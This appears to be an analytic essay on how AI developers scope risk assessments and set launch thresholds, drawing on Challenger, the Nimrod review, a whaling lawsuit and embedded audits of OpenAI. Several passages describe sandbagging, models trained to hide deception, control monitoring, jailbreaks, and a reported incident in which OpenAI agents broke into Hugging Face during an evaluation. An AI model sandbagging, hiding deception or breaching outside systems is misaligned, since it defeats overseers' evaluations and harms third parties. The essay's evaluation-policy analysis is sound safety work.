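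*Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, an engineer's account from the Online Ethics Center, describes one such step. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's presentation for the next mission acknowledged that the seals might behave the same way again and concluded, "Condition is acceptable." In tests that March, the seals lost contact with the metal for several seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. If Vaughan is right, a written threshold protects against this kind of drift only if the people who apply it cannot also accept breaches one flight at a time.

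### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He directed much of his criticism at the aircraft's safety case, the kind of structured argument that Pistillo wants AI developers to write.

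The military had outsourced the work to industry. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave put this down to "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'", since the aircraft had flown for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that supports an existing belief than for evidence against it.

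According to Parallel Project Training's summary of the review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people who compiled the safety case left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". A reader who thought the aircraft might be dangerous would have stopped to investigate those entries, but on the assumption that it was safe, they were just unfinished paperwork. Practitioners at Human Factors 101, in *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, describe the result as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one.

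This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because thirty years of flying gave people good reason to start out believing that the Nimrod was fairly safe. But the danger came from a hot-air duct combined with equipment that engineers later added for in-flight refuelling, so the aircraft's early record had little bearing on it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

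His review therefore supports doing safety cases properly rather than abandoning them. In a speech eight years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the old system, along with excessive length, obscure language and audits that looked only at process. He had proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from what might go wrong. The government set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It is less certain that safety cases work well even when people write them in good faith. Sujan (2016) notes that several high-risk industries accept them as a way of showing that a system is safe, but also cites studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a regulatory tool.

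### An assessment written after the contract

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study a project's effects early enough that the study can contribute to the decision and will not be "used to rationalize or justify decisions already made". In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to a whale hunt.

The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, gave up whaling in the 1920s because commercial fleets had nearly wiped out the gray whale. An 1855 treaty protected their right to hunt, and in 1995, after the whales had recovered, they asked the government to help them obtain an international quota. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) agreed in writing to propose one. It began studying the environmental effects only in 1997, after a lawyer for two conservation groups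 complained. On 13 October 1997 it signed a second agreement with the tribe. Four days later it published its final assessment, which found no significant impact, and the international meeting opened the next day.

Two of the three judges held that NOAA had broken the law because signing the 1996 contract was an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" made before the assessment. If the assessment had turned out badly, NOAA might have had to break its word to the tribe. The majority thought it highly likely that this risk had slanted the assessment, but they did not have to identify a false statement in it. They ordered a new assessment and put the burden on the government to show that it was objective.

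Under the ruling, an agency may still prefer a plan before it studies the effects, and it may support a proposal in the meantime. NOAA's mistake was to make a binding promise that was not conditional on the study's result.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, and his objections apply to much more than whaling. He wrote that the agency of course wanted a particular answer, or it would not have gone to the trouble of an assessment. In his view, the accuracy of the assessment was what mattered, and the majority had found nothing wrong with it. He warned that if courts punished agencies for recording a preference, officials would move their preferences into "the land of winks and nods" and choose assessors they could rely on to agree. He also denied that the contract was irreversible, because NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt.

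Later events partly supported both sides. In its new assessment, NOAA said it aimed to accommodate the tribe's whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible" without threatening the whale population, and it again found no significant impact. In December 2002 the court rejected this assessment too, because NOAA had not adequately examined the effect on local whales or the precedent for hunts elsewhere (*Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling*, Los Angeles Times, 2002). Starting again had not changed the agency's conclusion, and the judges found the faults by reading the assessment's contents, as Kleinfeld had wanted them to do the first time.

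### What carries over to AI tests

A drug stays the same while researchers study it. The Institute's aspirin trials published in 1980 and 2005 tested the same substance, and death meant the same thing as an outcome in both. An AI developer may keep training a model between the test and the release. Tests also become outdated as newer models become too capable for them. Some of the heart trials took more than ten years from first funding to publication, whereas the evaluation that Zhang and Esposito studied was out of date within weeks.

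A threshold that a developer writes a year ahead may therefore refer to a test that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, which is a reason to write or update it close to the time of testing. The heart trials suggest that a late declaration can still help if it comes before the results. But if a developer waits too long, as the Thiokol engineers did, managers with a launch date can dismiss the limit as something invented the night before.

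Most of the later heart trials also measured the harm that doctors wanted to prevent, whereas a set of laboratory questions is only a proxy for the harm. A developer could keep to its threshold for a score that has as little to do with the danger as the temperature of the propellant had to do with the seals.

A drug company wants to find an effect, so its researchers are tempted to measure many outcomes and report whichever one worked. By contrast, an AI developer that wants to launch would like its testers to find nothing dangerous, which they can achieve with a short test and weak elicitation. After registration was introduced, more heart trials found no effect, and that looked like a gain in honesty. But if more safety tests find nothing, testers could simply be trying less hard. Declaring a threshold score in advance does not prevent this unless the developer also declares how hard its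 testers will try to reach it.

No one could yet repeat Kaplan and Irvin's comparison for AI with much confidence either. Few developers have safety frameworks, and those that do differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to attribute a difference in their launches to thresholds.

The Challenger and Nimrod cases apply to AI launches better than the trials do, because they concern how people treat an unwelcome finding when a launch is due or a system has a good record. Staff at an AI company that has had five harmless releases are in much the same position as the engineers who had seen 24 shuttle flights return. They too can end up asking testers to prove that a model is dangerous. A decision rule can set the burden of proof in advance and require anyone who waives a threshold to tell the people who approve the launch.

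As in *Metcalf*, outsiders can judge a developer by comparing the date of its commitment with the date of its assessment, without guessing at its motives. The plaintiffs could compare the dates because NOAA had to give the court its records and answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not cover a private company's emails, so outsiders would depend on what the developer publishes and when. The developer can still make its promise conditional, as NOAA could have, by telling customers and investors that the launch date holds only if the model stays below the threshold.

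## Setting the scope of a risk assessment

A developer that promises to launch only if its model stays below a threshold can still determine the result by choosing what to test. Suppose Alder's model refuses most of the laboratory questions with its safeguards on and scores 12%. With the safeguards off it scores 44%, and when the testers also let it search the scientific literature it scores 57%. Only the last score crosses Alder's 50% threshold. If the decision rule doesn't specify which version of the model it applies to, managers can wait for all three scores, each honestly obtained, and pick the one that suits them.

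### Which decision, and which harms

The decision comes first because it determines who can do what with the model. The 12% matters a great deal if Alder plans to sell access through its website, but it is irrelevant if Alder plans to publish the weights, since anyone can then remove the safeguards. A biology test has little bearing on whether to let the model write code on the company's own network.

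Next the team lists the harms it will consider. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the abilities the company tracks: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others became research categories because OpenAI thought they could lead to severe harm, but they did not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the four areas it had tracked a year earlier, from the framework, choosing to handle it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

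A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for the research categories, so they had no level that a worrying finding could reach. Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible, because nobody can apply a threshold to something they can't measure. But one of the research categories was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and a model that did this could score too low in all three tracked categories.

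There are also several routes to each harm. Suppose Alder will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and its tests correctly show that the model's help with laboratory troubleshooting adds 0.5 in 10,000. If the model also helps people plan an attack and buy materials, and each of these adds 0.4 in 10,000, the total is 1.3 in 10,000 and the launch breaches the limit, even though the test results were correct.

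In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that regulators require developers to state and justify each assumption behind an evaluation. When testing an existing model, a developer has to assume that it has thought of all the important routes to harm, that a model able to cause the harm could also do the test tasks, and that its testers have drawn out as much ability as an attacker could. If it uses today's tests to predict what the next model can do, it also has to assume that some warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to halt development if a justification is inadequate or an evaluation gives a bad result.

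Applied strictly, the proposal would immediately stop much frontier development, since nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete. Many developers would see that as a reason to reject it, while Barnett and Thiergart would say the halt follows from how weak the evidence is. A regulator could still usefully adopt the declaration without the halt. For example, if Alder writes "we assume that attackers mainly need help with troubleshooting", a biologist outside the company can disagree.

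### Which version of the model

Even a single model has many settings. One is reasoning effort, which is how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran safety evaluations, on matters such as disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning effort it offers, because most use happens there. It ran capability tests at the highest effort to find an upper bound, which is cautious. Testing safety at the lowest effort gives a fair picture of ordinary use, but a determined attacker can pick another setting, and the results apply to that attacker only if extra reasoning doesn't make the model easier to misuse.

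A model's performance can also depend on its harness, the software through which it uses tools and keeps track of its work, as OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations. OpenAI recommends that reports specify which claim the setup was meant to test. Alder's 44% would support the claim that the model falls short of the threshold without tools, but not that it would fall short with the search tool Alder's customers will have.

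Developers should report results both with and without safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends. Readers who saw only Alder's 12% score with safeguards would not know what a thief could get from the model, while the 57% score without them, reported alone, would make a well-protected model look as dangerous as an unprotected one. With both figures, outsiders can see that Alder's case for launching depends almost entirely on the safeguards working. If Alder worries that publishing a high score without safeguards would attract thieves, it could publish only whether that score crossed the threshold and give the figure to a regulator.

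Outside testers need both versions too. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and a "railfree" version. It also received the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working through a problem.

For behaviour such as deception, earlier checkpoints can be more informative than the copy closest to the one customers will use, which testers naturally want. A model may pass a test for deception because training removed the tendency or because training taught the model to hide it. Testers who see only the finished model may be unable to tell which, but they have a better chance if they can compare copies from before and after that training.

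### Training, internal use or release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will evade the company's oversight. The LessWrong post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for a wider scope, because a lab's own staff can misuse an unreleased model, and a model with goals its developers did not intend can do damage from inside the company. The post calls for labs to publish policies on how they decide to scale up and how they limit risks from internal use. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection, to give outsiders some assurance that labs follow these policies. It accepts that openness can conflict with security and does not ask labs to share everything.

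An incident in July 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This would have fallen outside an assessment limited to what customers might do with a released model.

Assessments are harder to schedule when their scope includes training and internal use as well as release. The team can plan a release assessment by working back from the release date, but a company may train and use models continuously. It then has to choose its own checkpoints for assessment, such as before staff first give a model access to the internal network.

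### Total or marginal risk

The baseline is what assessors compare the model with. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), addressed to the US standards agency, argues for measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that baseline. Many dangers exist without AI, and an internet search already turns up much information relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's own study randomly assigned half the participants to use any source except AI and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The participants with GPT-4 did at most mildly better, and the difference was too small to be conclusive. Without the first group, the researchers would have credited GPT-4 with information the participants could have found online.

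The difficulty is deciding what already exists. Alder, a hypothetical developer, runs a trial with three groups of non-experts and will withhold its model if the model raises their success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

| What the group can use | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Textbooks and a search engine | 5% |
| The same, plus a rival's model already on sale | 15% |
| The same as the first group, plus Alder's new model | 17% |

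Alder withholds the new model if the comparison is with the first group, over which it adds 12 points, but launches it if the comparison is with the second, over which it adds 2.

Since attackers could use the rival's model anyway, 2 points is a fair estimate of what the launch itself changes. But every developer can make the same argument. If six releases in a row each added 2 points, the success rate would rise from 5% to 17% without any release exceeding the 5-point limit. A baseline that includes rivals' models works much like the clauses in some frameworks that let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors lack them.

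Measuring total risk would expose this build-up, because it counts all the danger, whoever caused it. But a single developer can't control that total. If Alder refused to launch whenever the success rate available to attackers exceeded 10%, it would have to withhold even a model that added no risk, because its rival's model would already have pushed the rate past that limit.

A risk assessment can compare a new model with the tools available at a fixed past date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. This stops the limit from moving with each release, and the developer is still responsible only for what its own model can do. However, it may block a launch that would make little practical difference. The developer can also report how the model compares with current models, so that a regulator, who can act on several companies at once, sees both the cumulative increase and how much each model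 adds.

### Assessing a whole company

Some dangers should not be assessed one model at a time. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. It could arise from the many agents a company runs internally, whichever model they use. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR set a goal of producing the first comprehensive assessments of this risk across the industry.

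METR now recommends a procedure with three parts. The first, alignment, broadly concerns whether a developer's internal agents would try to cause harm. Assessors analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether its training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. For the second part, control, they ask whether the agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Finally, they estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research, which helps show how quickly the first two findings could go out of date.

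Assessing only one part of a system can mislead. Agents with no recorded incidents may look safe until someone finds that the monitoring would have missed most incidents. Conversely, a company with many recorded incidents may just have good monitoring.

METR tried out much of this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, the company's use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own evaluations and added evidence from system cards, other published work and a red-team exercise inside a company. It wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

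METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of releases, and a second one ran from August to October 2026. The assessors therefore did not have to finish before a launch, but no launch waited for their findings. METR also drew on the first exercise when it evaluated a particular model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, for which OpenAI supplied updated answers to the questionnaire. The main limitation is that METR depended on the companies for much of its evidence and needed their approval to publish it.

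### Time, access and who sets them

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they at first had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. With more time, people could have checked more of it.

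The developer usually sets the limits of a risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful result, which leaves both choices to the developer. The Forum also distinguishes between robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods, and confirmatory ones, in which they check whether the developer did its assessment properly and drew sound conclusions. An assessor who only does confirmatory work may find errors in the developer's tests but is poorly placed to notice a harm the developer never considered.

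### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first arrangements on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work.

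| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
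| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely worded. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could count against any of these. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an outside check because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them.

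METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope.

Even for this one run, a clean sample would be weak evidence about rare misbehaviour, as in Kaur's calculations. To use invented numbers, if METR's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of ten million and found no misbehaviour, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10,000 of the transcripts contained any. The monitoring records should help METR search where misbehaviour is more likely, but they are less useful for finding failures that the monitors missed.

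#### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

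Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar requests for redaction. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

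However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on models during training and internal use, so the public will have to rely on the board committee for some of the models that matter most here.

#### The objections and OpenAI's reasons

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff talk to each other. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx is concerned because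 employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI dismissed them ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. They argue that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but they also know what an assessor would need to see, and the published terms support much of what they say about access.

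OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has published protocols on scope, disputes, employee discussions and publication, which it says balance deep access against security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

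Some of these reasons are good. An assessor with access to everything would be a serious security risk, and one employee's remark may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to require confirmation before publication. But that rule already stops assessors from publishing unconfirmed remarks, so OpenAI doesn't also need to choose whom they talk to for that purpose. Unrestricted conversations could help assessors decide where to look, even if they never published what they heard.

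Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important omission for launch decisions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect releases.

### A narrow scope or a broad one

OpenAI could reasonably defend METR's assignment on practical grounds. Three or four researchers can study one training run and reach a conclusion, but a survey of every kind of misalignment in a large company might never end. Assessors are already short of people. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the evaluations that companies and governments request.

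Launches also come quickly. METR lists evaluations of OpenAI models dated 27 February, 16 April, 7 August and 19 November 2025, and the longest gap between them is 16 weeks. An assessment as long as Apollo's, begun on any of the first three dates, would still have been running when the next model arrived. A company that made each launch wait for a broad assessment would either launch far less often or pressure the assessors to finish early. Some people would welcome fewer launches, but a company that has not accepted launching less often is more likely to pressure the assessors.

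A narrow scope is risky because people may draw a broad conclusion from it. "METR found no serious misalignment in this run" could easily become "independent assessors found OpenAI's models safe". A company that chooses the scope can also steer it towards areas where it expects to do well. This need not be dishonest, since those are often the areas it understands best and can most easily give access to.

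For a launch decision, a narrow assessment is usually better, provided the team publishes a list of what it left out and someone outside the launch team approves that list. Loss of control needs a broad assessment, because the danger begins before release and spans many models. A broad assessment can run on its own timetable, as METR's does, but the company should commit in advance to resolving any serious findings before the next launch. Otherwise, even a thorough assessment can always arrive too late to affect anything.

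### A scoping checklist

A team can write its scope on one page before testing. Alder's might look like this.

| Choice | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to sell access to the model through the company's website |
| Harms and routes | Biological weapons, through help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Left out, and why | Help with planning and buying materials, which a second team will test before launch |
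| Main assumption | Anyone the model could help to make a weapon would need it to answer questions like these |
| Model version | The final checkpoint with a search tool, tested with and without safeguards; the 50% threshold applies without them |
| Stage | Release only; a separate assessment covers internal use |
| Baseline | Textbooks and a search engine, with a rival's current model reported alongside |
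| Time and access | Four weeks; outside testers get both versions and may publish what Alder refused them |
| Who approved it | The head of safety and one outside biologist, before the first test |
| Choices that could reverse the verdict | The search tool and the baseline, so the team will report results for both alternatives |

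## Choosing the threshold, from acceptable harm to test score

Alder wrote a 50% threshold into its scope without explaining where the number came from. A number picked because it is round would still stop the company from reinterpreting its results later, but nobody could say why a model that scored 49% was safe enough to sell.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer first set a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept. The developer then builds risk models, which trace how an AI model's capabilities could lead to deaths or damage, and uses them to work out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk past that threshold. That level of capability becomes the capability threshold. At launch the developer relies mainly on the capability threshold, because it can test what a model can do more reliably than it can estimate risk.

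Starting from risk still affects the result. A developer that starts from abilities may restrict harmless ones. It may also set thresholds too strictly because it considers only whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that is. And it may unintentionally treat hacking far more strictly than biology, whereas estimating both risks in expected deaths or dollars would let it compare them.

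### How much risk is acceptable

Some regulators in other industries have looked at risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few have weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country, but Koessler and colleagues show that these figures vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators of the transport of dangerous substances treated a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter.

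A limit also means little until the developer says what it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three main ways a rocket launch could hurt people. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Likewise, a limit that covers only help with laboratory work should be stricter than one for biological weapons as a whole. The developer should also state the limit as an absolute increase, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than 5% more from shark attacks.

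Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Maritime regulators weighed costs and benefits using a ratio of benefit to risk borrowed from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

### A worked example

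Suppose two groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack that would kill thousands of people, and each has a 0.5% chance of success. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1%. If people will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added yearly risk from a new model, that chance can rise to at most 1.1%, so the model can raise each group's chance of success from 0.5% to at most 0.55%. The capability threshold is therefore a 1.1-fold increase in a serious attacker's chance of success.

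That limit is loose by the standards of other industries. An added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is ten times the level that British transport regulators called unacceptable for 1,000 deaths. The factor would be 1.0001 at the level they called acceptable.

By the same arithmetic, the two thresholds in Alder's original plan are inconsistent. Alder would accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but it set its capability threshold at a model that gives an attacker more than a 10% chance of success. A model just below that threshold could go on sale without extra safeguards, and with two attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise to almost 20%. The thresholds would be consistent only if attempts happened about once in a thousand years. Alder can either lower the capability threshold or admit that it accepts much more risk than it claimed.

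### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The figure of two attempts a year is an assumption. With twenty attempts a year, the permitted factor falls from 1.1 to 1.01; with one every five years, it rises to 2. The number of attempts may also depend on the model. If its release led a third group to make an attempt each year, the yearly risk would rise by 0.5 percentage points, five times the limit, even if the model made nobody more competent.

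Published estimates are no more certain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that laboratory accidents would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics disputed the assumptions behind even that range.

Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main weakness of risk thresholds, so they would let the thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that was too lax according to its own risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability brought large benefits. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but a company like Birch can always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues also concede that a risk threshold gives companies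 an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting up the estimate, so that one person estimates the chance that attackers acquire the materials, another estimates the chance that they produce a weapon, and nobody controls the overall figure.

A developer that doesn't state its guess is usually still relying on one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer with no declared limit still accepts some level of risk, implied by its choice of safeguards, that most outsiders cannot work out. If Alder writes down "two attempts a year", a counter-terrorism analyst can tell it if the figure is wrong. The calculation also exposes errors too large for better data to fix. Alder's two thresholds would conflict even if it had overestimated the number of attempts a hundredfold. But the figures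 are too rough to justify choosing between a factor of 1.1 and one of 1.2.

### Whether safeguards should count

The worked example assumes that every attacker can get the model's full help. Campos and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI, account for safeguards by setting thresholds in pairs. One threshold is for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger that is usually the model's score on a set of tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as how often users get round them each month. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold or pause development.

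In a fictional example using Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, a developer whose model scores 60% must reach a stated level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Choosing any two of the acceptable risk, the risk indicator (here, the Cybench score) and the control indicator (here, the security level) determines the third.

In the worked example, the risk indicator is the factor by which the model raises an attacker's chance of success, and the control indicator is the share of attackers who get the model's help despite the safeguards. The added risk is 0.1 percentage points in every row below.

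| Share of attackers who get the model's help | Highest permitted factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |

A developer with very good safeguards could therefore release a much more capable model. The share has to be of attackers rather than requests, because a safeguard that blocks 99% of requests may do little against someone who sends a thousand.

To connect the risk indicator to a test, Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to manage before it changed the odds of a particular harm. The experts might, for example, identify the hacking tasks that would raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then make up the test, so a score on it would correspond to a change in real-world risk. Campos and colleagues admit that developers still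 find it hard to put numbers on the link between tasks and harm.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that some thresholds should not take safeguards into account, because users can easily defeat virtually all of them, either with jailbreaks (prompts that trick the model into helping) or through further training. This is clearly right for a model with published weights, and the first row of the table applies. The argument is less convincing for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, because the research they cite dates from 2022 to 2024 and the developer may have newer evidence that its safeguards hold. The developer should have to produce that evidence, from a red team that tried hard to defeat the safeguards, before moving down the table.

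In the Berkeley recommendations, Raman and colleagues would also treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's probability of success by 25 percentage points or more, or took non-experts halfway to expert level. They chose these levels to leave a margin before the harm becomes severe. In the worked example, however, an extra 25 points per attempt would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to about 45%. The example's own limit is 0.05 points per attempt, which is 500 times smaller.

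The comparison is somewhat unfair. The probabilities Raman and colleagues have in mind often come from experts who grade written attack plans, and a plan with a good grade can still fail in the laboratory. Raman and colleagues also want developers to add an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood. They have a good reason not to set the limit at the smallest detectable increase, because developers would then have an incentive to avoid sensitive tests. Even so, a company that adopted the 25-point limit without converting it into yearly risk could accept far more danger than it meant to.

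### What a laboratory trial can detect

A capability threshold of 1.1 is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

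The researchers' preregistered primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

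The trial was imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They acknowledge choosing this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the primary endpoint. But people with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some benefit is plausible.

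If the pooled estimate applied to a whole attack, the factor of 1.42 would add 0.42 percentage points to the yearly risk in the worked example, about four times the limit. At the bottom of the interval, the models would make attacks less likely, while at the top they would add 1.62 points, 16 times the limit. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the true factor has about a 77% chance of being above 1.1.

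Whether the models pass depends on the burden of proof. A company that asked only whether the trial had found a significant effect would clear them. Raman and colleagues suggest requiring the average estimate or, more strictly, the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold, and these models would fail both tests. They also recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold. That is hardly possible here, because researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of telling a factor of 1.1 from no effect, starting from the trial's 6.6%.

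The trial is more useful for ruling out large effects. If Alder could show that its safeguards stop all but 6% of attackers, the added risk would stay within the limit even at a factor of 2.62. A test that can't detect a small increase in ability may therefore be good enough when the developer has strong evidence about its safeguards.

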